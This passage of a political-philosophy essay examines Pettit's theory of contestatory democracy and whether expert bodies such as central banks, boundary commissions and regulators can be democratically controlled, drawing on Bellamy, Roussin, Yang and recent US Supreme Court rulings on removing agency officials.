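Politicians have an electoral interest in nearly everything a government does, including taxes, schools and war, so the argument needs a limit. Spitz reports that some defenders of the European Union's unelected institutions would take only technical decisions that redistribute nothing away from elected politicians. This limit would not suit Pettit, whose examples include prison sentences, which are not purely technical, and interest rates, which move money between savers and borrowers.

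Axtmann objects that the people themselves do not decide which issues go to appointed officials, and he suggests that the range of these issues is very wide. He quotes Pettit and Frank Lovett as writing that empirical study must resolve questions such as whether social security should include a basic income, and inserts his own note that expert bodies would resolve them. A parliament can use evidence too, so a question that needs evidence may still belong to politicians.

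In the 2004 paper, parliament creates the commissions. But politicians also have electoral interests in this choice. They may gladly hand over decisions that would lose them votes either way, while a government that gains votes by spending in marginal seats has little reason to appoint a commission to stop it. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) says that the people must control the framework of government, and suggests citizen-initiated referendums, protected against lobbies, as a way to do so. Yet Pettit's 2001 paper criticised such referendums as a way of making policy. Rare votes on institutions differ from routine votes on policy, but a referendum on abolishing the sentencing commission, held a month after a horrific crime, would be open to the same passions that the commission was supposed to resist.

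Which questions politicians should hand over also depends on the country. In the imagined AI case, the state that hosts the developer would be a poor judge of whether to withdraw the model, because jobs and votes there depend on the company. The hospital's state has no AI industry and so no such conflict of interest. The distortions Pettit describes give its parliament much less reason to hand over the decision, so it would need another reason to join, such as the danger the model poses to everyone.

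### Bellamy's defence of party competition

The political theorist Richard Bellamy shares Pettit's ideal of freedom as non-domination but rejects his institutions. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* describes this as typical of modern republicans, who agree on the ideal but disagree about which model of democracy would secure it.

Bellamy (2007), in *Political Constitutionalism*, argues that elections between competing parties, with equal votes and majority rule, adequately protect people against domination. He calls the tyranny of the majority "largely mythical", because parties must recruit a wide range of minorities to form a ruling coalition. Parties also need votes, so they pay attention to people's interests. Judges have no such incentive, so in his view judicial review is itself a form of arbitrary rule. His main target is courts that can strike down laws, but much of his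 reasoning applies to any unelected body that decides in place of politicians.

Republicans have always wanted rulers to "hear the other side". Bellamy (2007), in *The forms of political constitutionalism*, a chapter of the same book, argues that a balance of power encourages rulers to do this, while separating powers removes the incentive. If he is right, the desire for re-election makes rulers listen, and Pettit has misjudged it. Bellamy also distinguishes reasoning by the public from a version of public reason that theorists stipulate in advance.

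This argument is persuasive on broad questions such as taxation, where majorities shift and losers may later join a winning coalition, but much less so on constituency boundaries. A party that draws the boundaries can shield itself from the competition Bellamy relies on, so he has good reason to welcome boundary commissions. Competition can also push all the parties the same way. If each fears looking soft on crime, prisoners gain nothing from the competition, because no party needs their support to win.

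*Political Parties and Republican Democracy* adds that a coalition of separate interests may simply reflect the bargaining power of its members. But the article criticises Pettit for undervaluing parties, which carry ordinary people's complaints into parliament and keep unpopular decisions in public view. In a rejoinder to Bellamy that draws on Pettit, Hickey argues that an individual with a grievance deserves reasons. A challenge can make the state clarify the aims of a measure and show that the harm it does to that person is necessary. He insists that wanting such reasons need not come from cynicism about elections.

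Pettit's paper on dispersed power is aimed at populists, who dismiss judges and regulators by asking "Who elected them?", but it also contains an answer to Bellamy. Pettit adds control over who gets the job, through open and constrained procedures for appointing unelected officials, to the courts, protest and reason-giving that he relies on elsewhere. He thinks a system with no control except elections leaves minorities exposed to the majority.

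Pettit also grants that party competition has considerable benefits. In Australia, legislators choose the prime minister and must keep supporting the government or risk its fall. A party can therefore promise a programme and carry it out, and a lobby has to win over a whole party or at least a minister. In the United States, where legislators vote as they like, a lobby may need to persuade only a few of them to block a bill. Pettit suggests this difference may explain why the United States suffers more from gridlock, lobbying and polarization, though he says the idea needs empirical checking. Australia combines its strong parties with an independent electoral commission, central bank and statistics bureau, and he treats it as a model of "moderately" dispersed power.

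Pettit's comparison of Australia with the United States suggests that expert bodies are compatible with vigorous party government, but it doesn't show that Australians would be less free without them. The United States also has an independent central bank, and the difference Pettit stresses is how the two countries choose their heads of government. His better evidence that elections are not enough comes from electoral boundaries and sentencing, where competition between parties either cannot correct the problem or helps to cause it.

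## Contestation as a form of democratic control

Pettit relies on contestation where elections fail to keep decisions in line with public reasons. Contestation means challenging a public decision before someone who can have it justified, changed or withdrawn. According to Roussin's *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie* (2013), Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) calls a government democratic on condition that people can always contest its decisions, both individually and together. Pettit calls this contestatory democracy. By this standard, an unelected regulator could be under democratic control if people can contest its decisions, and even a landslide election victory might not be enough to put a government under such control.

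### Authors and editors

Pettit compares citizens with a newspaper's writers and editors. Citizens have authorial control over policy because they collectively elect the representatives who write laws in their name. Each citizen individually also has editorial control, which is the power to challenge a law or decision that public reasons do not support.

The people could also edit collectively, by accepting or rejecting the government's proposals in referendums. Barros (2023) explains in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit* that Pettit prefers to give this power to individual citizens because the people as a collective body can dominate the people as individuals.

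According to Pettit, a newspaper's editors control its contents in three ways. They have virtual control over every article, including those they print unchanged, because they could have stopped it. They have inhibitory control when writers leave out what they expect the editors to reject. And they have interventional control when they reject an article, amend it or negotiate changes with the writer. Citizens can have the same kinds of control over government. Their control is virtual when they could object to a decision but don't, inhibitory when officials drop a plan because they expect opposition, and interventional when an objection changes a decision.

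Only interventional control requires citizens to do anything. The other two work on standby, like a driving instructor's second brake pedal. An editor who lets an article through without comment approves of it, because reading the articles is her job. But a citizen who says nothing about a fisheries regulation has probably never heard of it. Pettit even holds that editors share responsibility equally with the author for whatever they let through, and it would be harsh to hold citizens equally responsible for regulations they don't know exist.

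He does not think silence alone makes a decision legitimate. Barros reports his argument that if implicit consent were enough, any decision people did not resist by force would be legitimate. Virtual and inhibitory control therefore both depend on interventional control working when somebody tries it, since officials who know challenges always fail have no reason to anticipate them.

Comparing citizens to newspaper editors also leaves out the judges and tribunals that rule on citizens' objections. An editor has the last word on what is printed, but a citizen who objects to a decision has to persuade a judge or tribunal. The citizen is therefore more like a reader with a right to have complaints answered. Much of the disagreement about Pettit's theory is about the judges and tribunals that answer them.

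### What makes a challenge real

*Republicanism* sets three conditions for contestation. There must be a basis for it, meaning that officials decide on stated grounds that others can dispute. There must be a channel through which anyone affected can object, and a forum that can hear the objection and respond properly. Barros lists four conditions, because he separates access to the reasons from the requirement that those reasons be ones the community accepts as relevant. As a checklist for expert bodies, the conditions come to this:

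| Condition | What to ask | How a body might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Can people find out why the body decided as it did, in terms they can dispute? | It announces a result and gives no grounds, or grounds that nobody outside can test |
| Channel | Can everyone the decision affects bring a challenge, and soon enough for it to matter? | Only the firms it regulates may appeal |
| Forum | Does someone independent hear the challenge, with power to get the decision changed? | Complaints go back to the office that made the decision |

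A body has to meet all three conditions. Suppose a food regulator bans an additive, publishes its full reasoning, and invites complaints, but sends them to the team that wrote the ban. A baker could explain exactly where the reasoning went wrong, and the team could ignore him. If he could instead appeal to an independent tribunal but the regulator gave no reasons, he would probably lose, because he could not show which step was mistaken. This is why many legal systems impose a duty to give reasons.

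Contestation can work as a form of democratic control even if most challengers lose. Most challenges to a competent body ought to fail, and someone who loses after a fair hearing has some reason to put the result down to bad luck. Roussin compares Pettit's view with Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which a theory proves its worth by surviving attempts to refute it. Similarly, when a decision has survived every objection, we have good reason to presume that it serves the common interest. We don't have that reason when a regulation went unchallenged because no one had the money or knowledge to challenge it, just as a theory hasn't proved its worth if nobody has tried to refute it.

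### Vetoes, votes and protests

Someone who contests a decision has to argue that public reasons don't support it, and somebody else judges the argument. A veto would let them stop the decision without giving a reason. Pettit asks only that challengers have "some prospect of success". Giving everyone a veto would defeat his purpose, because any driver who could block a speed limit would have uncontrolled power over the people the limit protects.

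Voters don't have to give reasons, but a single vote counts for little and usually covers a whole programme of policies. Barros describes participation through elections as collective, indirect and positive, and contestation as individual, direct and negative. He thinks contestation is more precise than voting, though it may be less powerful. One person with a good case about one decision can win against the wishes of a majority, which is why Pettit expects contestation to help minorities more than elections do.

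Protest can also force a change, but it does so through pressure, without anyone having to rule on whether the protesters are right. Pettit seems to have come to view it more favorably. Roussin reports that in *Republicanism* Pettit acknowledged the great popular movements, such as those for civil rights and women's rights, but thought the tumult of popular protest unsuitable for hearing most complaints, and a great public debate often the worst way to examine them, because of the passion and partisanship it arouses. *Democracy* (Pettit 2024), the notes for a public lecture, simply lists protest in the media, the courts and the streets as the forms of contestation in which citizens take part directly.

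Both positions have some merit. A pensioner whose payments stop because of a clerical error needs a tribunal, and a march would be a poor substitute. But a group that every tribunal ignores may have to march before any of them will hear its complaints.

### Preventing challenges and hearing them

Newspapers issue guidelines and ask writers to discuss their ideas before they submit articles, so that editors have less to reject. Pettit thinks governments should similarly have ways to forestall contestation as well as ways to hear it.

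Pettit describes three kinds of device for forestalling challenges. Constitutional limits forbid conduct that people would certainly challenge, and with good reason. In Roussin's example, defendants don't each have to argue for a fair trial if the constitution guarantees one. Consultation lets people question a proposal before it takes effect, though Pettit warns that governments will consult their friends unless something forces them to consult impartially. Arm's-length appointments give decisions to people who don't face a politician's temptations, such as auditors, statisticians or equality commissioners.

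Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen hear the challenges that remain. They have to be separate from the elected politicians whose decisions they examine, or people with complaints would not trust them. A court may ask only whether a decision was lawful, but Pettit also wants specialised tribunals that can assess the merits of some administrative decisions.

Roussin finds it striking that Pettit uses the word "contestation" for institutions whose purpose is to keep contestation from happening. Her complaint is partly about words, but it matters for expert bodies because most of them are meant to forestall contestation. Taking control of interest rates away from ministers, for example, forestalls the complaint that they cut rates to win an election. But borrowers may then complain that the central bank raised rates further than the evidence warranted. In Pettit's terms, the bank has become an author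 and needs editors of its own, however good the reasons for creating it were.

### Bodies that act for citizens

In his recent lectures, *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) distinguishes independent appointed bodies that check other authorities, for instance by auditing them or prompting an investigation, from those that replace them in jobs such as running elections, setting interest rates and bringing prosecutions. He also describes indirect contestation, through bodies that "go proxy for the citizenry". His examples are non-governmental organisations, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies.

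Pettit treats central banks and electoral commissions separately from these examples, under the heading of selection, where citizens have control through the way officials are appointed and briefed. A central bank that raises interest rates is not contesting a decision on anyone's behalf, as an inspectorate does for prisoners when it exposes abuse in a prison. Anyone who wants to defend the bank as democratic has to show how people can contest what it does.

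It is also unclear what makes an inspectorate a proxy. The blog post *Democracy setup and control* (2007) explains a narrower sense in which Pettit earlier used the word. A deputy, such as a member of parliament, responds to what people want because of incentives like re-election. A proxy has no such incentive but indicates what people want, as a randomly chosen assembly does by resembling the population. Inspectors are neither elected nor chosen to resemble the population, so they stand in for citizens only as long as they pursue the complaints that citizens have, or would have if they knew the facts. Citizens therefore need a way to find out when an inspectorate has stopped doing this. The 2025 lecture partly meets this need by requiring those who make, execute or adjudicate the law to explain their decisions in public terms.

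The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon defends similar institutions on different grounds. In *La légitimité démocratique* (2008), he argues that the winners of an election speak only for a majority, so a democracy also needs institutions that serve everyone by keeping their distance from every party and interest. Independent authorities get their legitimacy from this impartiality. His earlier *La contre-démocratie* (2006) describes how citizens oversee those in power by watching, obstructing and judging them.

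Roussin draws on the history in the earlier book, where Rosanvallon argues that modern democracy began with plans to make popular oversight permanent. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for an elected council of censors to check whether the other branches had respected the constitution, and the French revolutionary Hérault de Séchelles wanted a national jury. Rosanvallon therefore denies that distrust of government is a sign of a modern crisis, or that oversight is just a liberal attempt to restrain democracy.

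Pettit thinks impartiality is not enough, because a committee that always decides fairly still dominates people if nobody can make it decide fairly. Rosanvallon's overseers would provide that control. But Pettit leaves much of the oversight to unelected officials, whereas Pennsylvania's voters elected their censors.

### Blocking without initiating

Contestation normally starts from an existing decision. People can use it to remove a bad rule, but those who want a new rule have nothing to challenge. This favours the status quo and whoever benefits from it. In the imagined AI case, the developer could try to contest the order withdrawing its model. If the authority had examined the model and left it on the market, the people endangered by a new pathogen would have had no order to contest.

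Pettit can reply that initiating policy is the job of elections. This reply works well for legislation but less well for an expert body, which has no electoral rival to offer better ideas. Parliament can change the body's mandate, but that is a slow way to get it to consider a good idea.

A more promising reply treats a refusal to act as a decision that people can challenge. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, and in 2003 it refused. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four, that the statute did not allow the agency's reasons for refusing. The Court required the agency to decide again on proper grounds but did not order it to regulate. This is roughly what an editor does when asking why nobody has written about a subject. Where people have a right to petition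 an expert body and receive a reasoned answer, they can at least use contestation to raise new proposals, although the body still chooses among them.

Delay is a separate problem. Pettit considers the related objection that dispersing power leads to gridlock. He replies that in Australia the two houses of parliament usually settle their standoffs because the governing party badly needs a compromise. His reply doesn't carry over to lawsuits against regulators, because a company that makes money for as long as a case lasts doesn't need a compromise and has good reason to keep contesting.

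### Roussin's objection

Roussin's main argument is that bodies which correct elected majorities may contest democracy more than they improve it. She criticizes the courts, commissions and agencies that do most of the contesting in Pettit's scheme, but not demonstrations, press investigations or campaigning groups.

Roussin first doubts that control through contestation belongs to the people. Pettit concedes that ordinary citizens take little active part in it, but replies that popular control does not require popular action. He argues that a division of labour, in which specialised groups and unelected bodies monitor government, keeps it in check more effectively. Roussin answers that this may well be more effective, but that doesn't make it popular control.

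Roussin also worries about how unelected bodies would themselves be corrected. Citizens disagree about what the common interest requires, and their representatives have already chosen one view of it. An unelected body that overrules those representatives in the name of the common interest replaces their view with its own disputable one. Roussin sees no way for citizens to appeal against this in Pettit's scheme, so she thinks it risks the domination he wants to prevent.

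Expertise cannot justify the body's power either. Roussin agrees with the philosopher David Estlund that knowing best does not make anyone the boss, but she finds his reason unconvincing. He argues that people can always reasonably dispute who the political experts are. She replies that societies do recognise engineers and economists as experts in their fields. Her own reason is that even an undisputed expert on nuclear engineering has no special right to decide nuclear policy, which involves more than engineering and binds everyone.

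This objection applies to some bodies much more than to others. An ombudsman who can only investigate and recommend cannot overrule anyone. A tribunal that cancels a regulator's decision is correcting another unelected body, and it overrides no majority decision unless the regulator was carrying out a clear instruction from parliament. Much of Roussin's criticism therefore does not apply to contestation against expert bodies. Her criticism is stronger against a court that strikes down laws, or an expert body that makes the final decision on something parliament would otherwise have decided.

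Pettit's later work is closer to Roussin's position. In 2013 she found it odd that he claimed the Roman tradition but never mentioned the tribunes, the magistrates who protected ordinary citizens against other officials. His 2024 paper on dispersed power does discuss them, along with Roman courts in which up to a hundred citizens acted as judge and jury. The lectures add citizens' assemblies to his list of proxies, and Roussin had cited the assemblies in British Columbia and Iceland as more democratic than regulatory agencies. But the common people of Rome elected their tribunes and sat in the courts themselves, so these precedents support Roussin's kind of oversight at least as well as they support an inspectorate.

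She does not want to abolish the contesting bodies. She suggests that parliament might choose some of their members, that professionals might sit alongside citizens chosen by election or lottery, and that members might serve shorter terms and be more accountable to parliament. Parliament might also take back some decisions, especially on constitutional rights.

Some of these remedies could bring back the pressures that independence was meant to remove. Pettit complains that American judges need the support of half the Senate, which encourages presidents to choose judges by party and lawyers to align themselves with a party. Shorter terms could have a similar effect on a regulator who wanted reappointment. Fuller reporting is safer, because a parliamentary committee can make a central bank explain its decisions in public without having the power to dictate them.

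## When the expert regulator is the dominating power

Roussin mainly worries about unelected bodies that overrule parliament. Most regulators rarely do that, because parliament has given them a broad instruction and left the details to them. In *Taming the Machine*, a doctoral thesis in political science, Yang (2024) argues that this ordinary power to decide the details can also dominate people, and that republicans are badly placed to deal with it because their ideal requires so much of it.

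People who depend on others for necessities are easy to dominate. In a town without ramps and accessible buses, someone who needs a neighbour's help to leave the house is at that neighbour's mercy. Pettit wants the state to supply such things and to restrain large companies, which might otherwise set working conditions as they please. Officials then have to inspect the factories and decide who qualifies for help. On Yang's reading, Pettit expects them to carry out laws that the public controls through the legislature. Yang thinks this control is too weak, and that even perfect control would leave a problem.

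### Discretion

Officials have discretion when the law leaves a decision to their judgement. A social worker may have fairly specific criteria for deciding which elderly people get help at home, but must still judge whether a particular person meets them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, has much more discretion. Congress told it to assure safe and healthful conditions "so far as possible", and the agency had to write the rules itself.

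Pettit wrote in 1997 that nobody's welfare should depend on the whim of a street-level bureaucrat. Republicans could still accept discretion if officials used it only to find the best means to ends the people had chosen, and if people could challenge the results. Yang doubts that a real state can meet either condition.

The people's chosen ends are often vague. In Edmonton, Canada, forty-nine randomly selected citizens spent six Saturdays studying the city's budget with help from officials. They called for "a change in thinking" through both incentives and disincentives, which could justify almost any budget. One panel is weak evidence about legislatures, which can redraft a bill until it is clear. The workplace regulator's mandate is better evidence, since Congress wrote it and could get as much drafting help as it wanted.

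Challenging the results is difficult too. Legislators can hold hearings, cut an agency's budget or rewrite its statute. But they delegated because they lacked time and knowledge, and supervision requires both. Rewriting a statute to correct an agency can also reopen old disputes about the policy. Courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and citizens often cannot see what officials do or what effects it has. Yang gives the example of a worker who develops cancer after twenty years in a chemical plant. The regulator may have allowed too much exposure, but the worker probably can't show what caused the illness, and so has little evidence to bring to a tribunal.

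This argument depends partly on Yang's definition, which treats discretion as dominating because written laws cannot fully bind it. But Pettit asks whether people can control a power, which doesn't require a rule for every use of it. If an independent tribunal hears appeals against a social worker's refusals, the social worker can be under control without following a formula. The chemical plant is a harder case because the worker there has a right to complain but no way to make anyone act on the complaint.

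Yang does not want to abolish discretion, which can also protect people. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people who have an impairment, have a record of one, or are regarded by others as having one. Inspectors can check the first two largely from medical records, but the third requires them to judge how an employer sees a job applicant. Dropping the third category to limit discretion would leave people at the mercy of employers who deny them work because of an impairment they don't have.

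### Central banks as the test

Yang's second argument is about bodies deliberately placed outside the legislature's direction. Central banks are a good test because economists have worked out in detail the case for insulating them. A government can use monetary policy to boost the economy temporarily. But if firms and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation with no gain in jobs. A central bank avoids this problem if its officials care more about inflation than politicians do and can resist political pressure.

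This defends the bank's place in a democracy only if different groups would agree on what far-sighted monetary policy looks like. Yang, drawing on a 2015 review by José Fernández-Albertos, doubts they would. Central bankers often have to balance inflation against employment, or stability at home against stability abroad, and each choice benefits some people and harms others. If the public agrees only on loose principles, the bankers settle the rest according to their own preferences. The economist Joseph Stiglitz asked why people insulated from politics should be expected to share their society's values.

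Calling monetary policy technical also does not explain why it in particular should go to experts. Many of the reasons for taking interest rates away from politicians apply equally to taxes and spending, which politicians still mostly control.

A central bank's power can also spread beyond its mandate. Its success depends on government budgets, so it has a reason to influence them. A survey of 24 central banks found that in about half, central bankers met government officials to coordinate monetary and fiscal policy. These meetings are weak evidence that central banks influence budgets, since the governments may be influencing the banks. The European Central Bank went further and made its commitments to monetary stimulus conditional on national governments' fiscal policies. Such conditions are more troubling because a government in financial trouble can hardly refuse them, and voters who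 dislike the resulting cuts cannot vote out the people who set the conditions.

Other people can still influence officials who are insulated from politicians. Yang relies here on a 2013 study by the political scientist Christopher Adolph, which traced the careers of some 600 monetary officials in 20 countries over five decades. Adolph found that concern about their next job made these officials susceptible to "shadow principals", people who have no formal authority over the central bank but can help or harm an official's later career.

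Pettit objects to politicians drawing constituency boundaries because they have a stake in the outcome. A central banker who hopes for a particular job also has a stake, and it is less visible than a politician's well-known wish to be re-elected. Adolph's finding shows that officials still have personal interests when they don't have to fear losing an election, though it doesn't show that central bankers set interest rates worse than ministers would. The authority in the imagined AI case could have a worse version of this problem if few employers besides the developers it regulates wanted its examiners' skills.

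### Yang's dilemma

Pettit accepts that insulated bodies must be forced to be impartial, and in the 2004 paper he relies on deliberative polls and public challenge to do this.

Yang replies that a poll cannot compel anyone. And if polls and similar devices could keep experts faithful to the common good, they should work on legislators too, and nobody would need the experts. Public challenge has more force, but Pettit has insulated bodies help run it. They consult the public on proposals and hear complaints, so they help decide which objections count as reasonable.

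Yang's dilemma depends on the same device working equally well on people with different motives. A legislator who agrees to a fair map may lose her seat because of it, even if she publishes good reasons for her decision. Boundary commissioners have no seats to lose, so having to give reasons may be enough to keep them honest. The dilemma is therefore a weak objection to electoral commissions, but a more serious one to central banks, whose officials have careers at stake and whose guidelines are much looser than a rule about equal constituencies.

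Circularity is a worry only when a body hears complaints against itself, or when several bodies protect one another. An ombudsman who hears complaints about the tax office, for example, is not judging the ombudsman's own conduct.

Yang adds that if people control the state mainly through legislation, any body insulated from the legislature is a potential dominator, whatever it does. This inference is too hasty, because Pettit also counts contestation as control, and parliament can still rewrite a central bank's mandate. But the bank's decisions are also hard to contest. A borrower who thinks it raised rates without good reason ordinarily has no tribunal to go to.

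### Usurpation

Yang's third argument would apply even to officials whom the public controlled perfectly. It comes from the political theorist Patchen Markell (2008), who thinks Pettit has noticed only one of the things that republicans feared about slavery. Slaves are subject to a master's will, but they also have little part in the affairs that affect them, because others run their lives as parents run children's lives. Roman citizens and magistrates resented Augustus both because he could interfere with them as he liked and because he left them very little to do in politics. Markell calls the second wrong usurpation, which occurs when one party takes over too much of the activity, whether or not anyone can check that party.

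Markell's example, as Yang recounts it, is the East India Company, whose reforms in the name of the rule of law and secure property made British rule less arbitrary but also extended it. Pettit would still call the Company's rule domination, because Indians had no control over it, so the example does not quite isolate the problem.

Suppose the residents of a fishing village have always settled among themselves how much each boat may catch. A fisheries agency then takes over. It sets fair quotas, publishes its reasons and allows appeals to an independent body. A family that the other villagers used to bully may now be freer in Pettit's sense, but the villagers no longer run their fishery.

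Yang thinks the republican state does this on a large scale. In Pettit's 1997 book, the state is even responsible for providing the public space in which citizens are supposed to argue, through planning, transport and support for community broadcasting. Pettit could reply that citizens still influence the laws officials carry out, and that fixed routines stop officials from treating people paternalistically. He could also say that a society whose members want different kinds of life can't be expected to value political activity for its own sake.

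Yang answers that participation also has practical value because it maintains the habit of contesting decisions, on which Pettit's theory depends. The political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram have found some support for this. When a public programme treats people as a problem, they tend to conclude that participation is futile, and they often fail to claim benefits they are entitled to. But people whom a programme treats with respect are more inclined to take part in public affairs. This research is therefore evidence against demeaning administration more than against administration in general.

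The argument also applies less well to boundary commissions, because they took a job away from politicians, and few citizens had ever drawn an electoral map. It has more force in fields such as housing or local planning, which people might otherwise manage together.

### Control through an elected president

One remedy for a dominating regulator is to put it under an elected official. The conservative majority on the U.S. Supreme Court defended this remedy in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), when it held that Congress could not stop the president from removing the bureau's single director at will. Chief Justice Roberts argued in part that an independent director endangered liberty, because the director could use the state's coercive power against millions of citizens and businesses.

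Roberts made a related argument in *Slaughter*, the 2026 ruling that let President Trump fire a trade commissioner. The dissenters pointed out that people and firms had organised their affairs around independent agencies. Roberts replied that Americans had a more important interest in their constitutional liberties, and that spreading power among officials whom the president cannot remove also spreads responsibility. He denied that independence produces neutral expertise, and said it often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress.

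Emerson's *Liberty and Democracy Through the Administrative State* (2022) had already criticised the political theory behind such rulings. Emerson argues that the conservative justices use "liberty" to mean at least three things, namely making decisions without coercion, being able to plan around clear and stable rules, and being able to contest and control the making of rules. They also use "democracy" inconsistently. In cases about Congress giving lawmaking power to agencies, they stress that legislators speak for the people, but in cases about removing officials, they stress the president's popular mandate and neglect Congress's authority to design the agency. Emerson concludes that the main effect is to increase the power of the unelected Court.

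The distinction between kinds of liberty also helps in assessing *Slaughter*. A president who can replace the commissioners may make the agency answer for its coercion, but each new president can also reverse its policies, which makes it harder for people to plan. And dismissing commissioners at will gives people with a grievance against the agency no new way to contest its rules.

For Pettit, this last point is decisive. As Yang explains, Pettit once required only that something force the powerful to track people's interests. He later required that the people subject to a power control it themselves, because otherwise they depend on the goodwill of whichever third party does the forcing. A president who can fire regulators is such a third party. Voters have some control over the president, but only through a single vote that covers every issue at once, and they cannot vote out a second-term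 president, who is barred from running again.

Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that the ruling puts within the president's reach all the powers Congress had given the agencies, which include making rules and judging disputes as well as enforcing the law. A business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, he wrote, but then face a hostile rule from the trade commission, a hearing at the workplace regulator and prosecution for a new offence under securities rules. Congress could take the powers back, but presidents would probably veto the attempt. He valued electoral accountability but thought it could not be the only consideration.

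Gorsuch wants the courts to stop Congress from delegating so much. Justice Sotomayor would have kept the independent commissions, and her dissent quoted a warning from the First Congress about the "baleful influence of the royal prerogative" on officers who served at the Crown's pleasure. The justices disagreed partly about which arrangement republicans should fear more.

Trump's firings had changed the trade commission well before the Court ruled. It is supposed to have five members, with no more than three from one party, and by the day of the decision it had two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably also lets the president fire the members of dozens of other agencies at will. Congress could still require an agency to have a quorum or a supermajority before it acts, though this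 might stop it from acting quickly or at all. The Court has also never questioned the general procedures that Congress sets for agencies, such as the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that they give notice of proposed rules and invite comments. So Congress can still make such agencies easier to contest, though it has mostly lost the power to insulate them.

Federal Reserve governors kept their protection. Ballotpedia quotes Roberts as writing that letting Trump remove Lisa Cook before her lawsuit was over "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment". If Yang is right about central banks, the two rulings together have oddly removed the insulation of the trade commission, whose orders companies can fight in court, and kept that of the central bank, whose interest-rate decisions almost nobody can contest.

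### Control by the people regulated

Other critics, the legal scholars Christopher Havasy (2024) and K. Sabeel Rahman (2025), would bypass the president and look to direct control by the people whom agencies regulate. This fits Pettit's definition much better, because the people subject to the power would control it.

A regulator's decisions affect several groups, and some are less able than others to take part in making them. Canada limits how much milk farmers may sell, which raises dairy prices considerably. Yang reports that the system has lasted for decades because dairy farmers are organised and vocal and shoppers are not. If an agency let everyone affected share control but only the farmers took part, it would probably serve the farmers.

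Congress once tried to correct this imbalance by having agencies subsidise consumer groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. Many of the programmes did not last, because unfriendly budget officials and congressional committees had to approve their funding. Yang adds that a group relying on such subsidies depends on the state's goodwill. A guaranteed source of money would reduce this problem, but the legislature would still have to create that source.

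John McCormick, one of the "plebeian" republicans concerned with the power of the rich, proposes a bolder plan. He would choose fifty-one citizens by lottery, excluding the wealthy, and let them veto measures, call referendums and start impeachments. Yang thinks such an office could make the American drug regulator resist pharmaceutical companies, but doubts that it could judge how much risk the regulator should accept for a likely benefit. That doubt is strange, because how much risk is worth taking is partly a question of values. Experts can estimate a drug's risk, but patients have at least as good a claim to say whether it is worth taking. The exposure limit in the chemical plant is a better example for Yang's doubt, because the facts themselves are uncertain there.

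Yang proposes treating vague statutes as unfinished, and officials as more than people who carry out laws. Officials, legislators and citizens would go on working out what the statutes should mean while applying them. This gives citizens a say at the point where decisions affect them. But someone who contests a decision needs a standard to judge it by, and an official who is still helping to write the law can more easily say that the decision was consistent with it. Yang recognises this worry and replies that Pettit himself wants to spread lawmaking across several forums, which makes the proposal consistent with Pettit's theory but doesn't supply the standard.

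### Who would hold the power instead

Republicans can ask all of these critics who would have the power if the expert body lost it. Often it would be a president or minister, whose power may be less controlled than the regulator's was, and in other cases a private company. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that other agencies whose Democratic members Trump fired protect people from discrimination and abuse at work and from unsafe products. A worker who can no longer complain to such an agency is still subject to the employer's power, with one less check on it.

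This reply is a strong answer to anyone who would abolish the regulator to get rid of its discretion. Without a regulator, the plant manager would decide how much of a chemical workers breathe in, and a regulator that must publish an exposure limit is easier to challenge than a manager who need not have one. But a regulator can still dominate workers, even if it does so less than the manager would. The reply gives no reason to leave the regulator as it is, and Yang never suggested giving its job to the manager.

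The reply about insulation works well against the Supreme Court's remedy, as Gorsuch's example of the business out of favour shows, but it is much less convincing as a defence of central banks. A country can keep ministers from setting interest rates and still make the bank publish its members' votes, restrict the jobs they take after leaving and forbid it to bargain over budgets. The point about private power can even count against insulation. If the shadow principals in Adolph's study include private employers, a bank protected only from politicians may be exposed to the kind of power that republicans wanted the state to restrain.

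The reply hardly answers the charge of usurpation, because the villagers have still lost control of their fishery even if presidents and companies push citizens aside too. Pettit can say that they have lost something other than freedom, since he values participation only as a means to non-domination. Yang's practical point is harder for him to answer. If people who never run anything become worse at contesting officials' decisions, then non-domination itself is a reason to leave some work with them. A republican fisheries agency might let the villagers keep setting their own quotas and step in only when stocks fell or a family complained of unfair treatment.

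## The charge that depoliticization serves elites

The agency that took over the villagers' fishery may have meant well, but some political scientists, many of them British, doubt that governments usually do when they create such bodies. They think politicians hand decisions to experts largely to escape blame for unpopular policies, often while keeping a good deal of influence over those policies. Others think banks and large companies benefit most. On either view, politicians' self-interest could be what leads them to create the expert bodies that Pettit proposes as a remedy for it.

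### Delegation as statecraft

The political scientist Peter Burnham gave the standard definition in 2001. As Wamsley (2024) explains it in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, depoliticization is a form of statecraft that places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". Statecraft here means the methods a government uses to win elections and look competent. Suppose ministers want high interest rates to bring down inflation but know that many voters will suffer. If they give the decision to a central bank that shares their aim, they get the policy while voters direct their complaints at the bank. Burnham (2015) writes in a later chapter, *Depoliticisation*, that politicians can "paradoxically enhance political control" in this way.

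Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller (2006) distinguished three tactics. The British examples come from the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010:

| Tactic | What politicians do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Give the decision to a body at arm's length | The Bank of England sets interest rates |
| Rule-based | Adopt a rule that leaves them little discretion | The "golden rule" that, over the economic cycle, government borrows only to invest |
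| Preference-shaping | Persuade people that there is no real choice | The claim that global markets force every government to adopt similar policies |

Flinders and Buller call these tactics "arena-shifting" because they move the politics elsewhere rather than remove it. Only the institutional tactic creates an expert body, and it is the only one that Pettit's argument could justify. If a minister persuades everyone that globalization has settled the matter, for example, there is no decision that a citizen could contest.

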